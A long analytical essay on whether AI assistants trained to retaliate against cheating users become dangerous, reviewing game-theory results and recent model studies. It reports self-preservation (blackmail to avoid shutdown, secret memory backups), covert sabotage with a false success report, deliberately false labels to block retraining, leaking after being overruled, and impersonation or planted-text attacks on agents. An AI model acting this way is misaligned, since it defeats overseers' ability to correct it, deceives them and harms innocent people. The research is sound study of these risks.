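A cheat who wants to reform may first apologise. *From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) tested how four much newer models respond to an apology: Mistral Large 3, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The experiments ran between August and October 2026, and stronger versions of some of these models have appeared since.

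Two copies of the same model played a prisoner's dilemma with penalties instead of rewards. In the standard version, each agent got 2 penalty points if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got none and the other agent got 10. Two other versions used somewhat different penalties. The researchers told the agents the outcome of a first round they had not played, and each agent chose whether to apologise. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in a second round.

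In a second experiment, an agent that apologised could also offer compensation by taking over some of its victim's penalty points. The table covers cases where one agent had defected against a cooperator and then apologised.

| Model | Wrongdoer then cooperated | Victim then cooperated | Both cooperated after compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 29 of 29 cases |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 8 of 8 cases |
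| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 3 of 14 cases |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 1 of 30 cases |

The first two columns of percentages come from the experiment without compensation. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always cooperated after apologising, but their victims often defected against them. Many victims therefore hurt an opponent that had already reformed. Victims running on Mistral were the least forgiving, and usually defected even after their opponent had accepted a loss to compensate them.

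The agents decided for themselves when to apologise or offer compensation, so these figures don't show that either changed anyone's behaviour. The researchers report a clear comparison after one-sided defection only for Claude. Wronged Claude agents cooperated in 76 per cent of cases when the wrongdoer had apologised and 46 per cent when it had not. Compensation was not linked to cooperation in the same way. Both Claude agents cooperated in 9 of 16 cases after an apology without compensation, but in only 3 of 14 after an apology with it. GPT-5.5 offered compensation in all but one case, so its perfect record may have little to do with the payment.

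A victim may defect to punish the other agent, to avoid another 10-point penalty, or simply because defecting minimises its own penalty in a single round. Some defections may also have been mistakes. The researchers labelled defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and in one exchange a Claude agent proposed that both sides "cooperate" by choosing Option A. Both did, so the record shows mutual defection. Ufeoshi and colleagues give this as an example and do not estimate how often such confusion occurred.

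Other exchanges look more like strategy. One Gemini victim wrote that it had been cooperating to help both sides, and warned that it would have to defect if its opponent kept defecting. The opponent promised to cooperate, and both did. The threat depended on the opponent's future conduct, and the victim dropped it when that conduct improved.

A history of cooperation also seemed to help. When Mistral agents knew only about the latest round, in which one had exploited the other, both defected in all 30 trials. When they also knew about the round before, both cooperated in 103 of 480 trials, and in almost all of those, both had cooperated before the offence. Mistral may thus forgive a lapse by a previously cooperative partner more readily than repeated bad behaviour.

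Polite language did not reliably predict how the agents would behave. Mistral agents almost always apologised after an opponent exploited them, although they had done nothing wrong themselves, and then cooperated only about 20 per cent of the time. An assistant could similarly apologise to a customer for a problem and then refuse their next genuine claim, and testers who checked only its tone would miss the retaliation.

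### Has any model shown a lasting grudge?

Researchers testing for a grudge would have to let a wrongdoer reform, remove any benefit from further punishment, and check whether the model still treated the wrongdoer worse than others. None of the experiments above did all of this. Ufeoshi and colleagues ended their experiment after one further choice. The silent Gemma agents defected for long stretches, but their opponents were usually defecting too, so the original reason for retaliating remained.

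When GPT-5.2 could not chat with its human opponent, it often kept defecting until the end of the game. This is the closest behaviour to a grudge, but it also fits grim trigger, which an agent can follow without spite. Showing that GPT-5.2 had a motive beyond deterrence would require a case in which continued defection lowered its own payoff and could not influence anyone.

A model's written reasoning may not reveal such a motive. Tirapongprasert and colleagues took the rounds in which their deceptive agents had promised to cooperate and compared planned betrayals with promises the agents meant to keep. A simple classifier given the agents' private reasoning could not tell the two apart better than chance, but one given the model's internal activity separated them perfectly. Only 25 of the 1,261 rounds were honest promises, and the agents had been instructed to deceive, so the same method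 might work less well on a motive that nobody put there deliberately.

An agent also needs memory to hold a grudge. Many agents start each session with no record of earlier ones except what is in their files. The matplotlib agent's personality file described its files as its memory and included an instruction to read and update them. Such an agent could be furious with someone in one session and retain no trace of it in the next, unless it had written something down. The lesson to "fight back" appeared in a public blog post, and it is not known whether the agent ever read it again. Similarly, if a shop's assistant added "dishonest, do not trust" to a customer's record, every later session could begin with that judgement. The customer would then be treated as if the assistant held a grudge, even if the model itself had no lasting hostility.

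## Could retaliation against users become resistance to developers?

Suppose the supplier has trained the shop's assistant to punish customers who lie to it or insult it. A year later, the supplier decides to retrain or replace the assistant. The assistant might then treat the supplier as it learned to treat those customers. The argument for this has five steps:

1. The assistant learns to impose costs on people who wrong it.
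2. To apply that lesson, it must recognise when someone has wronged it, so it comes to treat itself as a party that people can injure.
3. Retraining alters its values, shutdown ends its work, and adversarial testing, in which developers provoke a model to find its faults, closely resembles abuse. The assistant can take any of these for an injury.
4. It then takes the people responsible for wrongdoers.
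5. It makes them pay, or resists them, when it has the means.

The weakest step in the argument is the move from injury to wrongdoing. People suffer many losses without thinking that anyone has wronged them. An employee who loses a job because a shop closes, for example, has not been cheated by the owner. A customer who lies about a parcel breaks the terms of the shop's offer, but a supplier that retrains its own assistant breaks no terms, and under the rules that developers write for their models, the models should accept retraining. An assistant that had learned to punish only broken terms would therefore have no reason to punish the supplier, though one that had learned to make anyone who crosses it regret it might.

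However, resistance doesn't depend on that step. An assistant that treats shutdown as a loss has a reason to prevent shutdown even if it blames nobody. If it values punishing cheats, it has a reason to avoid retraining that would stop it from punishing them, even if it has no notion of being hurt. Most of the evidence from current models concerns these more direct motives.

### Can a model treat itself as injured?

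Training an assistant to retaliate does not necessarily teach it that people can injure it. If every sample conversation shows a lie that costs the shop money, the lie injures the shop. In the single games described earlier, GPT-4o rarely punished for its own loss but almost always punished for another player's, so a model can punish on behalf of others without punishing on its own behalf. The assistant is more likely to learn that people can injure it if the supplier also trains it to punish people for insulting it.

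Such a lesson can affect behavior well beyond the training examples. In *Consciousness Cluster* (Chua and colleagues, 2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 600 short examples in which the model said it was conscious and had feelings, while still describing itself as an AI. They then tested it on 20 preferences that the examples never mentioned. The model now sometimes expressed sadness about being shut down. It also expressed dislike of having its reasoning monitored and a desire for lasting memory and more autonomy. Two open models changed in the same directions, but less.

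The model's conduct changed less than its opinions. When a simulated user asked it to contribute to a plan for monitoring AI reasoning, it sometimes added clauses that limited the monitoring, but it did so openly. It still helped with tasks that it said conflicted with its preferences, and the researchers never saw it subvert one. However, most of their tests measured what the model said. Cooperation also has several parts that can change separately, as *When AI Says It Feels* (2026) reports for models trained on text about autonomy and self-preservation. For example, how accurately those models answered when a user pressed an opinion on them did not change together with how readily they revised an answer.

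In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) looked for signs of injury inside 25 open models. They averaged each model's internal activity as it processed sentences about pain, including grief, humiliation and repeated failure, then subtracted the average for sentences about fear, disgust, bad news, harmless sensations and neutral facts. The result is a direction, a pattern of activity whose strength can vary from moment to moment.

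They then measured this pattern in 420 short conversations, on a scale where 0 is the average conversation and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Conversations with harm aimed at the model, such as insults or repeated rejection of its work, averaged +0.43, compared with −0.35 for ordinary conversations and −0.60 for conversations about the user's own suffering. When the researchers rewrote hostile messages so that users aimed the same words at themselves, the pattern's rise above ordinary conversations shrank by about half. The models were therefore responding to the target of the abuse as well as its wording.

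The researchers took their readings just before the model replied, so the pattern could track harm to whoever speaks next, including a character the model is playing, rather than harm to the model itself. Threats of shutdown also scored only +0.23 on the pain direction, compared with +0.70 on a similar direction for fear. These models seem to represent shutdown more as a future danger than as an injury already done, which would make attempts to prevent it more likely than revenge.

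### Does injury lead to harm?

Tagliabue and colleagues also tested whether the pain direction affects what a model does. They first fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to stop automatically denying that they have feelings, then offered them a choice between two buttons and described what each would do. In some trials they steered the model by adding a direction to its internal activity while it worked. The table gives the share of first choices in which the 32-billion-parameter model took the first option.

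| Choice | No steering | Random direction | Fear | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 83% |
| Delete its own weights, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 88% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% |

The pain direction made the model destructive, but its choices fit neither revenge nor self-protection. It deleted its own weights, the numbers that make up the model, at least as readily as the user's photos. When the researchers asked which button was better to press and which was worse, it gave the harmful button as the answer to both questions on 52 per cent of prompts. It also pressed a button offering free relief from pain less often than the unsteered model did. The researchers conclude that steering disrupts the model's avoidance of harm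 rather than making it try to escape pain. They found these effects in a single family of models and within a narrow range of steering strengths. At half the strength, most choices barely changed.

Mistreatment alone did not have this effect. The researchers took 140 conversations in which a user gaslit, insulted or dismissed the model, and offered the buttons without any steering. The model never chose to delete the photos in 560 first choices, although the pain direction was active in these conversations. Deleting photos of someone's children is an extreme response, so the model might still have chosen a milder form of retaliation if one had been available. But the result suggests a model can represent harm to itself without hurting anyone in response. Retaliation training would reward the assistant for hurting a user who had hurt it, a connection the model did not make here.

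### Desperation and anger

In April 2026, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Williams (2026) explains the method in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical assessment of such research. Sofroniew's team collected short stories in which a character feels a particular emotion, covering 171 emotions, and recorded the model's internal activity as it read them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average across the other emotions' stories. This gave them directions for emotions such as "desperate", "calm" and "angry", which they could measure or use to steer the model.

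In one test, an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and read in a company's mail that it was about to be shut down and that the executive responsible was having an affair. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, the model blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of cases without steering. The "desperate" direction rose sharply as the model weighed its options, then fell back when it returned to ordinary emails. Steering toward "desperate" made blackmail more common, and steering toward "calm" made it less common. The released version rarely behaves this way.

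The blackmail was an attempt to prevent shutdown, so it is evidence of self-protection rather than punishment. Desperation also does not require a sense of injury. In The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, Nicole Rust describes the same desperation direction becoming active when Claude had used much of its computing budget, and Claude then reasoning that it needed to work efficiently.

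Anger is closer to retaliation. The Decoder reports that a moderate increase in "angry" raised the rate of blackmail, but that at high levels the model revealed the affair to the whole company. This would defeat the threat, because the executive has a reason to cancel the shutdown only while the assistant can still keep the affair secret. Exposing it also gives him a new reason to want the assistant gone.

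This complicates the earlier argument that spite can serve as a commitment device because a wish to harm makes threats believable. A threat deters people only if they also believe that complying will spare them, and an assistant angry enough to strike before they can comply gives them no such assurance. The shop's assistant would make this mistake if it publicly accused a customer who was about to repay the money from a false claim.

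Strong steering can also damage a model's behaviour in general. In experiments by Tagliabue and colleagues, many models repeated themselves or produced nonsense at high steering strengths. The model may therefore have switched from blackmail to exposure because it could no longer plan, regardless of which emotion was steered.

Williams adds other reasons to be cautious about interpreting these directions. Steering towards "happy" and steering towards "sad" both reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant state alone does not seem to cause it. The Anthropic team found separate directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker, but none specific to the Assistant. The model used the same directions for itself, users and characters in stories. When it blackmailed the executive, it might have been writing what a desperate employee in a thriller would do. The executive would be blackmailed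 either way, but the explanation affects what retaliation training is likely to do. If the model is playing a character, the training matters mainly through the kind of character it suggests.

### Acting against a developer

More recent models have resisted developers in more elaborate simulations. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for scenarios in which leading models would behave badly, then ran each scenario 20 times per model. In one scenario, the model was a research agent at an AI company, and its team planned to remove another model's internal representations of introspection. The agent had already objected because it believed this would take away the other model's ability to withdraw consent. The project lead had overruled the agent and restricted its right to post messages, but said the restriction was not a punishment.

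In the most fully described run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reasoned that cancelling the job openly would fail because the team would restart it. It planted a file of zeros where the training program would look for its instructions, so the job appeared to run normally but removed nothing. It then reported success, and admitted the change only when the project lead asked direct questions.

Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened without permission in 19 of its 20 runs and hid what it had done in 11 of them. Of the eleven other models, only Kimi K2.6 acted covertly, in one run. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the work in 13 runs, GPT-5.5 in 7 and Grok 4.3 in 3, but all three models told the team.

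Losing its posting rights had harmed Gemini slightly, but the reasoning that Lynch and colleagues quote is about how to stop the experiment, not how to hurt the person who had overruled Gemini. In another run, after the project lead caught it, Gemini decided to confess in the hope that an investigation would halt the work. In both runs, Gemini seems to have been protecting another model rather than taking revenge.

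In a separate scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 played an assistant inside Anthropic and found evidence that the company was about to publish a misleading safety result for a new model. The leadership reviewed its concerns and told it to drop the matter. After the company went ahead with the release, Claude tried to email outside auditors. When the system blocked the email, it gave evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a question for a channel shared with safety researchers at other companies. Models rarely leaked information themselves in this scenario, and the highest rate was 3 runs in 20, for Claude Opus 4.7. A model can therefore act against a developer that it believed had wronged other people, in this case everyone who relied on the safety result, but none of these scenarios shows a model punishing a developer for injuring the model itself.

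Self-protection appeared most plainly in a simulation based on the matplotlib incident. The operator told an agent running on Gemini to wrap up its work before a shutdown, and the agent's instructions said to comply gracefully. The agent first copied its memory files to a public site and asked readers to keep copies. When the operator told it to remove the backup, it deleted the visible request and made a secret copy. Lynch and colleagues give no rate for this behaviour, so the simulation shows only that it can occur.

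### Protecting a habit from retraining

An assistant could also resist retraining because it values what the retraining would remove. Lynch and colleagues tested this by having models judge transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, either to help with experiments meant to distress AI systems or to support mass surveillance. Each judge had to label whether Sonnet had complied. The correct label was always "no", but the researchers told the judge that transcripts labeled "no" would be used to train future models not to refuse such instructions.

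Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, gave the wrong label in 86 per cent of 90 attempts, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 74 per cent. When the researchers reversed the consequence, so that a false label would count against the refusal, the rates fell to 17 and 3 per cent on the same transcripts. In some of its written reasoning, Opus 4.8 described the training as a change to future versions of itself. Elsewhere it objected only that the training would make AI systems less willing to refuse harmful requests.

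Clearer instructions helped considerably. With a stricter definition of compliance, Mythos Preview's rate of false labels fell to 7 per cent, and it often declined to give a label at all. With the looser definition plus an official option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the false label in 17 per cent of attempts. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other companies' models gave false labels in 1 to 14 per cent of attempts in the original test. However, the researchers chose transcripts about matters Claude models tend to care about, so other models might behave similarly when their own values are at stake.

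This is the most direct danger for a developer that regrets having trained an assistant to punish. To remove the habit, the developer might use a copy of the assistant to sort conversations into fair and vindictive ones. If the assistant valued punishing cheats as strongly as Claude valued these refusals, the copy could label cruel replies as fair and so protect the habit from correction. It could do this without feeling injured or blaming the developer. Nobody has tested this with a retaliating model. A developer could reduce the risk by using an unrelated model as the judge and checking a sample by hand.

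### How much would retaliation training add?

As far as anyone has reported, none of these models was trained to punish users, so self-protection and sabotage can arise without retaliation training. Such training might strengthen an existing tendency, but no experiment described here measures by how much.

The rates are also uncertain. Lynch and colleagues adjusted their scenarios until some models misbehaved, so the results are unsuitable for ranking models or estimating how often real agents act this way. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. Such suspicion can hide bad behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal representation of being tested, the model's rate of blackmail in the original scenario rose from 0 to about 7 per cent. Training can also reduce such behaviour, and Anthropic reports substantial progress on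 the blackmail scenario in later models.

Some evidence suggests that an assistant can become more guarded towards users without becoming more dangerous to its developers. *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026) built 2,000 pairs of replies to everyday requests and used them to find directions for trust in six open models. Both replies in each pair helped the user, but only one relied on a claim that the assistant could not check. The study then steered the models towards distrust in simulations where emails revealed that the models were about to be replaced or restricted. At the strongest steering setting, harmful actions such as blackmail and leaking fell below 6 per cent of runs in five of the six models.

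Distrust differs from retaliation because a distrustful assistant protects itself from false claims without punishing anyone for them. The steering also applied to the emails, so the models may have doubted the news of their replacement and had less reason to act on it. The strongest setting also made some models less useful on harmless tasks. Still, the result is evidence against the idea that any wariness towards users must become resistance to developers. It favours training the shop's assistant to check doubtful claims rather than to punish the people who make them.

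A developer could measure the effect of punishment by extending the experiment proposed earlier, in which copies of a model learn different responses to the same cheating users. Each copy would then go through the shutdown and labelling tests. The copy that learns only a plain refusal would serve as the baseline, because data that looks ordinary can itself increase resistance to shutdown, one of the eight side effects that Ye and colleagues deliberately searched for. Another copy could learn to punish insults to the assistant instead of fraud against the shop. If only that copy resisted shutdown more than the baseline, the danger would come from teaching a model that people can wrong it. If the copies that punish fraud also resisted more, developers would need to do more than keep wrongs against the assistant out of the training data.

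## Could an assistant punish innocent people, by mistake or because they were framed?

An assistant that never resists its developers can still punish an innocent customer. The shop's records might show the wrong parcel, so that an honest claim looks like a lie. Or somebody might frame the customer by making them appear to have wronged the assistant. Game theorists have studied honest mistakes for decades and have a good remedy for some of them, but it is designed for random mistakes, and framing is deliberate.

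### How one mistake spreads

After one mistake, two tit-for-tat players take turns defecting, and their average score falls from 3 points a round to 2.5. If the player whose turn it is to defect then cooperates by accident, both return to cooperation, but if the other player defects by accident, both keep defecting until another error.

Suppose errors are rare and turn defection into cooperation as often as the reverse.

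| What the pair is doing | Where the next error leads | Share of rounds in the long run | Average points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | Taking turns defecting | 1/4 | 3 |
| Taking turns defecting | Mutual cooperation or mutual defection, with equal probability | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Both defect | Taking turns defecting | 1/4 | 1 |

In the long run, the pair must return to mutual cooperation as often as it leaves. Every error during cooperation ends it, but only half the errors during alternation restore it, so the pair spends twice as long alternating as cooperating. The same reasoning applies to mutual defection. The long-run average is therefore

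(1/4 × 3) + (1/2 × 2.5) + (1/4 × 1) = 2.25.

Two players who chose at random would do just as well, as *Automata representation of successful strategies for social dilemmas* points out.

The error rate does not appear in this calculation. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. What matters in the long run is the balance between the two kinds of error. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves (2015), in *Evolution of cooperation in a particular case*, give a formula for this. If accidental defections are ρ times as likely as accidental cooperation, the average with the shop's payoffs is

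(3 + 5ρ + ρ²)/(1 + ρ)².

This gives an average payoff of 2.25 when ρ is 1 and about 1.69 when ρ is 3. As ρ grows, the average approaches 1, the payoff from permanent mutual defection.

Rarer errors delay the decline. If each player makes an error in 1 per cent of rounds, the expected payoff is still 2.90 in the tenth round, 2.58 in the fiftieth and 2.38 in the hundredth, so a customer who makes three claims a year would hardly notice the decline.

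The feud also continues only if both sides retaliate. Most honest customers presumably don't start lying because a shop has wrongly refused a claim. Under tit-for-tat, a customer who stays honest loses 3 points for each error, and the assistant then goes back to paying claims. The long feuds are more likely if the customer also uses an AI agent that retaliates, or if the assistant uses a harsher strategy, such as grim trigger.

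### Forgiving one defection in three

Molander's remedy was to add some unconditional generosity. Under this strategy, now called generous tit-for-tat, the assistant always responds to cooperation with cooperation but forgives a defection with probability q. A higher q ends feuds sooner, but if q is too high, customers can profit from lying.

A customer who lies in every round gets 5 points when the assistant forgives the previous lie and 1 point when it doesn't. If the assistant forgives with probability q, the customer averages 5q + (1 − q), or 1 + 4q, points per round. An honest customer gets 3, so constant lying scores no higher than honesty as long as q is at most 1/2.

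A customer who lies only once is harder to deter. The lie earns 5 points. In the next round the customer is honest again and gets 3 points if the assistant forgives the lie or 0 if it refuses to pay, for an average of 3q. Two honest rounds would have earned 6 points, so a single lie doesn't pay if

5 + 3q ≤ 6, or q ≤ 1/3.

The assistant can therefore forgive one defection in three, at random, without giving anyone a reason to lie. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves state Molander's limit for any payoffs as

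min{(2R − S − T)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)},

where T, R, P and S stand for the 5, 3, 1 and 0 points of the shop's game.

When two players both forgive at this rate, a mistake leads to only two retaliations on average before one of them forgives. With errors in 1 per cent of rounds, their long-run average is 2.97 points instead of 2.25.

The limit of 1/3 applies to customers who expect to keep coming back. If the chance of another round is δ, the condition becomes 5 + 3qδ ≤ 3 + 3δ, so q can be at most 1 − 2/(3δ). With a δ of 0.8, the assistant can forgive at most one lie in six. With a δ of 2/3, it can't forgive any, and even strict tit-for-tat barely deters a single lie. So to deter lying, the assistant has to forgive the smallest share of apparent lies from the customers it sees least often, even though it has the least evidence about them.

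Generous strategies have also done well in competition with others. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves describe a computer experiment that Nowak and Sigmund published in 1992. It began with 99 randomly chosen strategies and one close to tit-for-tat, which means it almost always copied the other player's last move. Strategies that earned more became more common. Those close to constant defection spread first, and then the one close to tit-for-tat overtook them. Much later, a strategy that forgave about a third of defections replaced all the others. Núñez Rodríguez and Neves proved that the same outcome can occur in a population with only three strategies, though not from every starting mixture.

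Real people seem to respond well to generosity too. Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar found in *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* that errors made people cooperate less with a partner who strictly followed tit-for-tat, and that a more generous partner could overcome this effect. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, 60 people played against preset strategies. Half faced "extortionate" strategies, designed never to earn less than the other player, and half faced generous ones. People cooperated 67.7 per cent of the time with the generous strategies and 34.2 per cent with the extortionate ones, although both gave them similar incentives to cooperate. The generous strategies earned over 18 per cent more than the extortionate ones.

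A reminder may be enough to make a language model more forgiving. *Playing repeated games with large language models* reports that GPT-4, an early OpenAI model, started cooperating again after a defection once the researchers told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. A shop could include that reminder in its assistant's written instructions, though one old model's behaviour in one game is weak evidence that this would work.

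### Other ways to allow for mistakes

*How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Wu and Axelrod, 1995) compares generosity with two alternatives, one of which is contrition. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts the other side's retaliation without retaliating in turn. If the shop's assistant were contrite and learned that its records had shown the wrong parcel, it would not punish the customer for how they reacted to the wrongful refusal. This works only if the assistant finds out about its mistake.

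The other alternative, Pavlov, changes its move whenever the last round went badly. It suits the shop poorly. Against a customer who always lies, a Pavlov assistant pays and gets nothing, so it refuses in the next round. Refusing earns it only 1 point, so it pays again. The liar alternates between 5 points and 1, averaging 3, which is what an honest customer earns.

An assistant with a long record of a customer's behaviour could use statistics to decide what to forgive, instead of forgiving at random. *Balancing Cooperativeness and Adaptiveness in the (Noisy) Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proposes a strategy that forgives defections unless they are significantly more frequent than the known error rate would predict. Suppose 5 per cent of honest claims look false, and a business customer has made 100 claims. Honest error should produce about 5 apparent lies, with a standard deviation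 of about 2.2. Eight apparent lies, 1.4 standard deviations above the average, could easily be chance. Twelve would be 3.2 standard deviations above it and probably not chance. A careful cheat could still lie just rarely enough to avoid suspicion, and few customers make enough claims for the test to be very informative.

Tirapongprasert and colleagues argue that a cooperative agent can safely forgive only if it can tell an honest mistake from deliberate exploitation. They use this to explain why messages made the agents in their games more forgiving.

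### When the wrong person pays

The strategies above assume that each player remembers who did what. *Crosstalk in concurrent repeated games impedes direct reciprocity* (Reiter, Hilbe and colleagues, 2018) studies what happens when players mix up their partners. If Charlie has just defected against Bob, Bob might retaliate against Alice, who has always cooperated.

One simulation placed a player that always defected in the middle of a grid with 24 players who used tit-for-tat with their neighbours. Before each interaction, a player had a 50 per cent chance of applying its attitude towards its last partner to its current one. Defection eventually spread to the whole grid. When the 24 players instead forgave a third of defections, only the defector's neighbours earned less.

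Forgiveness withstood fewer mix-ups when each player dealt with more people. In groups of 16 with one constant defector, the forgiving players still earned more than the defector when such mix-ups occurred up to 85 per cent of the time, if each player dealt with only two others. When everyone dealt with everyone, the limit was 41 per cent. An assistant that serves thousands of customers has many more people to confuse. It could mix up two customers with similar names, or become suspicious of everyone in the afternoon after a run of frauds that morning.

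An assistant can also remember every fact correctly but still misjudge what counts as a wrong. Some models in the games described earlier punished the most generous players. The matplotlib agent attacked a maintainer over a task that, according to The Shamblog, the project had set aside for beginners to learn on.

### How many flagged users are guilty?

Even a good detector can flag more innocent people than guilty ones when wrongdoing is rare. Suppose 100 of a shop's 10,000 users exploit it. A detector that catches 95 per cent of them and wrongly flags 2 per cent of everyone else would flag 95 guilty users and 198 innocent ones.

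| | Exploit the shop | Innocent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 95 | 198 | 293 |

Only 95 of the 293 flagged users, or 32 per cent, are guilty. The detector classifies 98 per cent of all users correctly, yet an assistant that punished everyone flagged would punish about two innocent people for each cheat. For 95 per cent of flagged users to be guilty, the detector could flag only 5 innocent users, or about one in 2,000.

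The share of flagged users who are guilty depends heavily on how common exploitation is. With the same detector, about 5 per cent of flagged users would be guilty if one user in 1,000 were a cheat, and 84 per cent if one in ten were. Nobody has a reliable estimate of how many users cheat AI assistants, since the audit by Zeng and colleagues could not detect polite fraud.

The number of false accusations also depends on whom the detector checks. Suppose it checks only people who report a broken parcel, and these include all 100 cheats and 500 of the honest customers. It then wrongly flags 10 people instead of 198, and 90 per cent of the flagged users are guilty. A developer can therefore avoid many false accusations by having the assistant check only a particular kind of claim. That protection would disappear if the effects of retaliation training spread beyond those claims and the assistant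 began looking for wrongdoing in every conversation.

### Framing an innocent customer

The errors described so far were accidents. A person who wants to harm a customer or avoid blame can also frame someone innocent, in several general ways.

- In impersonation, someone else deals with the assistant in the customer's name.
- Shared accounts put one person's conduct on another's record. A teenager's false claims can count against a parent, even if the teenager never meant to frame anyone.
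- Planted text places an accusation in a document, message or record that the assistant will read and may trust.
- In a false report, someone openly accuses the customer of something the customer did not do.

AI agents that act for customers make it even harder to tell who is responsible. RMIT's *The Repost #09* (2026) cites the researcher Esteban Ponce de León, who warns that people can pass their intentions through AI systems and then deny responsibility for what the systems produce. If a customer's agent files a false claim with a shop, the customer may have ordered it or may know nothing about it. An assistant that punishes the account holder will sometimes punish a person whose software made a mistake, but accepting "my agent did it" as an excuse would let any cheat use it.

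Suppose someone frames 100 of the innocent users, and the detector flags half of them. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 9,800, or 196 people. Including the 95 cheats, 341 users are now flagged, and 28 per cent of them are guilty. The fall from 32 per cent looks small, and a developer who monitored only overall accuracy might not notice it. But the framed users' risk of punishment has risen from 2 per cent to 50 per cent.

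That change also weakens deterrence. What deters a customer from cheating is the extra punishment they can expect if they do it. With a penalty of 10 points, a cheat expects to lose 9.5 and an ordinary honest customer 0.2, so the difference is

(0.95 − 0.02) × 10 = 9.3.

A customer whom others have framed faces a 50 per cent risk while honest. If cheating still raises that risk only to 95 per cent, the difference is

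(0.95 − 0.50) × 10 = 4.5.

A fraud worth 6 points would now be worthwhile for the framed customer, though not for the ordinary one. If the assistant were certain to punish someone whatever they did, the penalty would not deter that person at all.

The developer could restore the original deterrent by raising the penalty to about 20.7 points, since 0.45 × 20.7 is 9.3. A framed customer who stayed honest would then expect to lose 10.3 points, more than the entire original penalty. Harsher punishment therefore does more harm to people who are framed, and it gives others more reason to frame them. Nobody gains much by framing a neighbour if the shop will only ask the neighbour for a photograph. If the assistant publishes accusations, a malicious person can easily damage the neighbour's reputation.

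The figure of 100 framed users would therefore probably rise with the severity of the punishment. The framer also has little to fear, because the evidence points to someone else. Training assistants to retaliate so that people can't exploit them would thus give people a new way to exploit them, by directing the retaliation at someone else.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) studied how people could mislead AI agents in a realistic setting. They set up six agents with OpenClaw, the software behind the matplotlib agent, and gave them email accounts, a chat server, control of their own computers and files that served as memory. Four agents ran on Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model, and two on Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail. Nobody had trained the agents to retaliate,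 but several tests show how an agent could punish someone innocent.

In one test, a researcher posed as the owner of an agent called Ash. Ash recognised the impostor in one conversation and refused to obey, but in a separate conversation, with no record of its earlier suspicions, it accepted the same person as its owner. It then deleted its memory files on the impostor's orders and handed over administrative control. If the impostor had used Ash to harm someone, the victim might reasonably have blamed the real owner.

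In a later test, after the two weeks, a researcher again posed as Ash's owner and told the agent that a certain person was trying to harm the owner and all Jews. The supposed attacker had the same name as the villain in the Book of Esther, which might have made a careful reader suspicious. Ash sent the accusation to its email contacts, and within minutes several people were asking about it. Ash also tried to post it on Moltbook, the social network for agents, but Moltbook had suspended its account for an unrelated reason.

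Ash did this because it was following what it took to be its owner's instructions in an emergency, not because it held a grudge. A punitive disposition would make such an agent easier to use against an innocent person, because whoever framed that person would only have to make the accusation and could leave the agent to decide on the punishment.

A researcher added a list of "banned members" and their alleged offences, such as violence and violations of privacy, to a document that Ash used as a source of rules. When someone asked Ash to enforce the bans, it removed members from the chat server without asking for evidence of the offences. One of those removed was a researcher on the study.

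An agent outside the study also put Ash itself on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials, after Ash wrote on Moltbook about an earlier incident. A researcher had told Ash a made-up password as a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting a single email, so it reset its own email program instead. Ash behaved badly by cutting its owner off from a working email setup, but it had stolen nothing, and the researcher whose secret it was had asked for the deletion.

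### Deceptions that failed

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. A researcher tried to get Ash to spread a false system announcement to other agents, and then to accept fake signs of authority. Ash refused every time, though the researcher used more than 14 variations of one approach.

In another test, a researcher emailed the two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, claiming to be their real owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. If the agents had believed this, they would have cut off their rightful owner. Both refused, but they checked the claim through the owner's chat account, which the email said had been stolen. A thief controlling that account would have reassured them too. Each agent then took the other's agreement as support, although both were relying on the same account.

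Shapira and colleagues describe the agents' resistance as extremely shallow. The study's website, *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, 2026), lists the same case as one of six examples of safe behaviour, because the agents reached the right answer. Both descriptions are fair, but the method matters more to an innocent customer than one correct outcome. Using the same method, Doug and Mira would have kept obeying a real thief and treated their real owner as the fraud.

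Doug and Mira also warned each other about people. When Doug noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to both of them, it told Mira, who decided to stop granting such requests from that researcher. The suspicion was justified, but agents that pass on true warnings can also pass on false ones, so after seeing this exchange the researchers designed the test with the false emergency.

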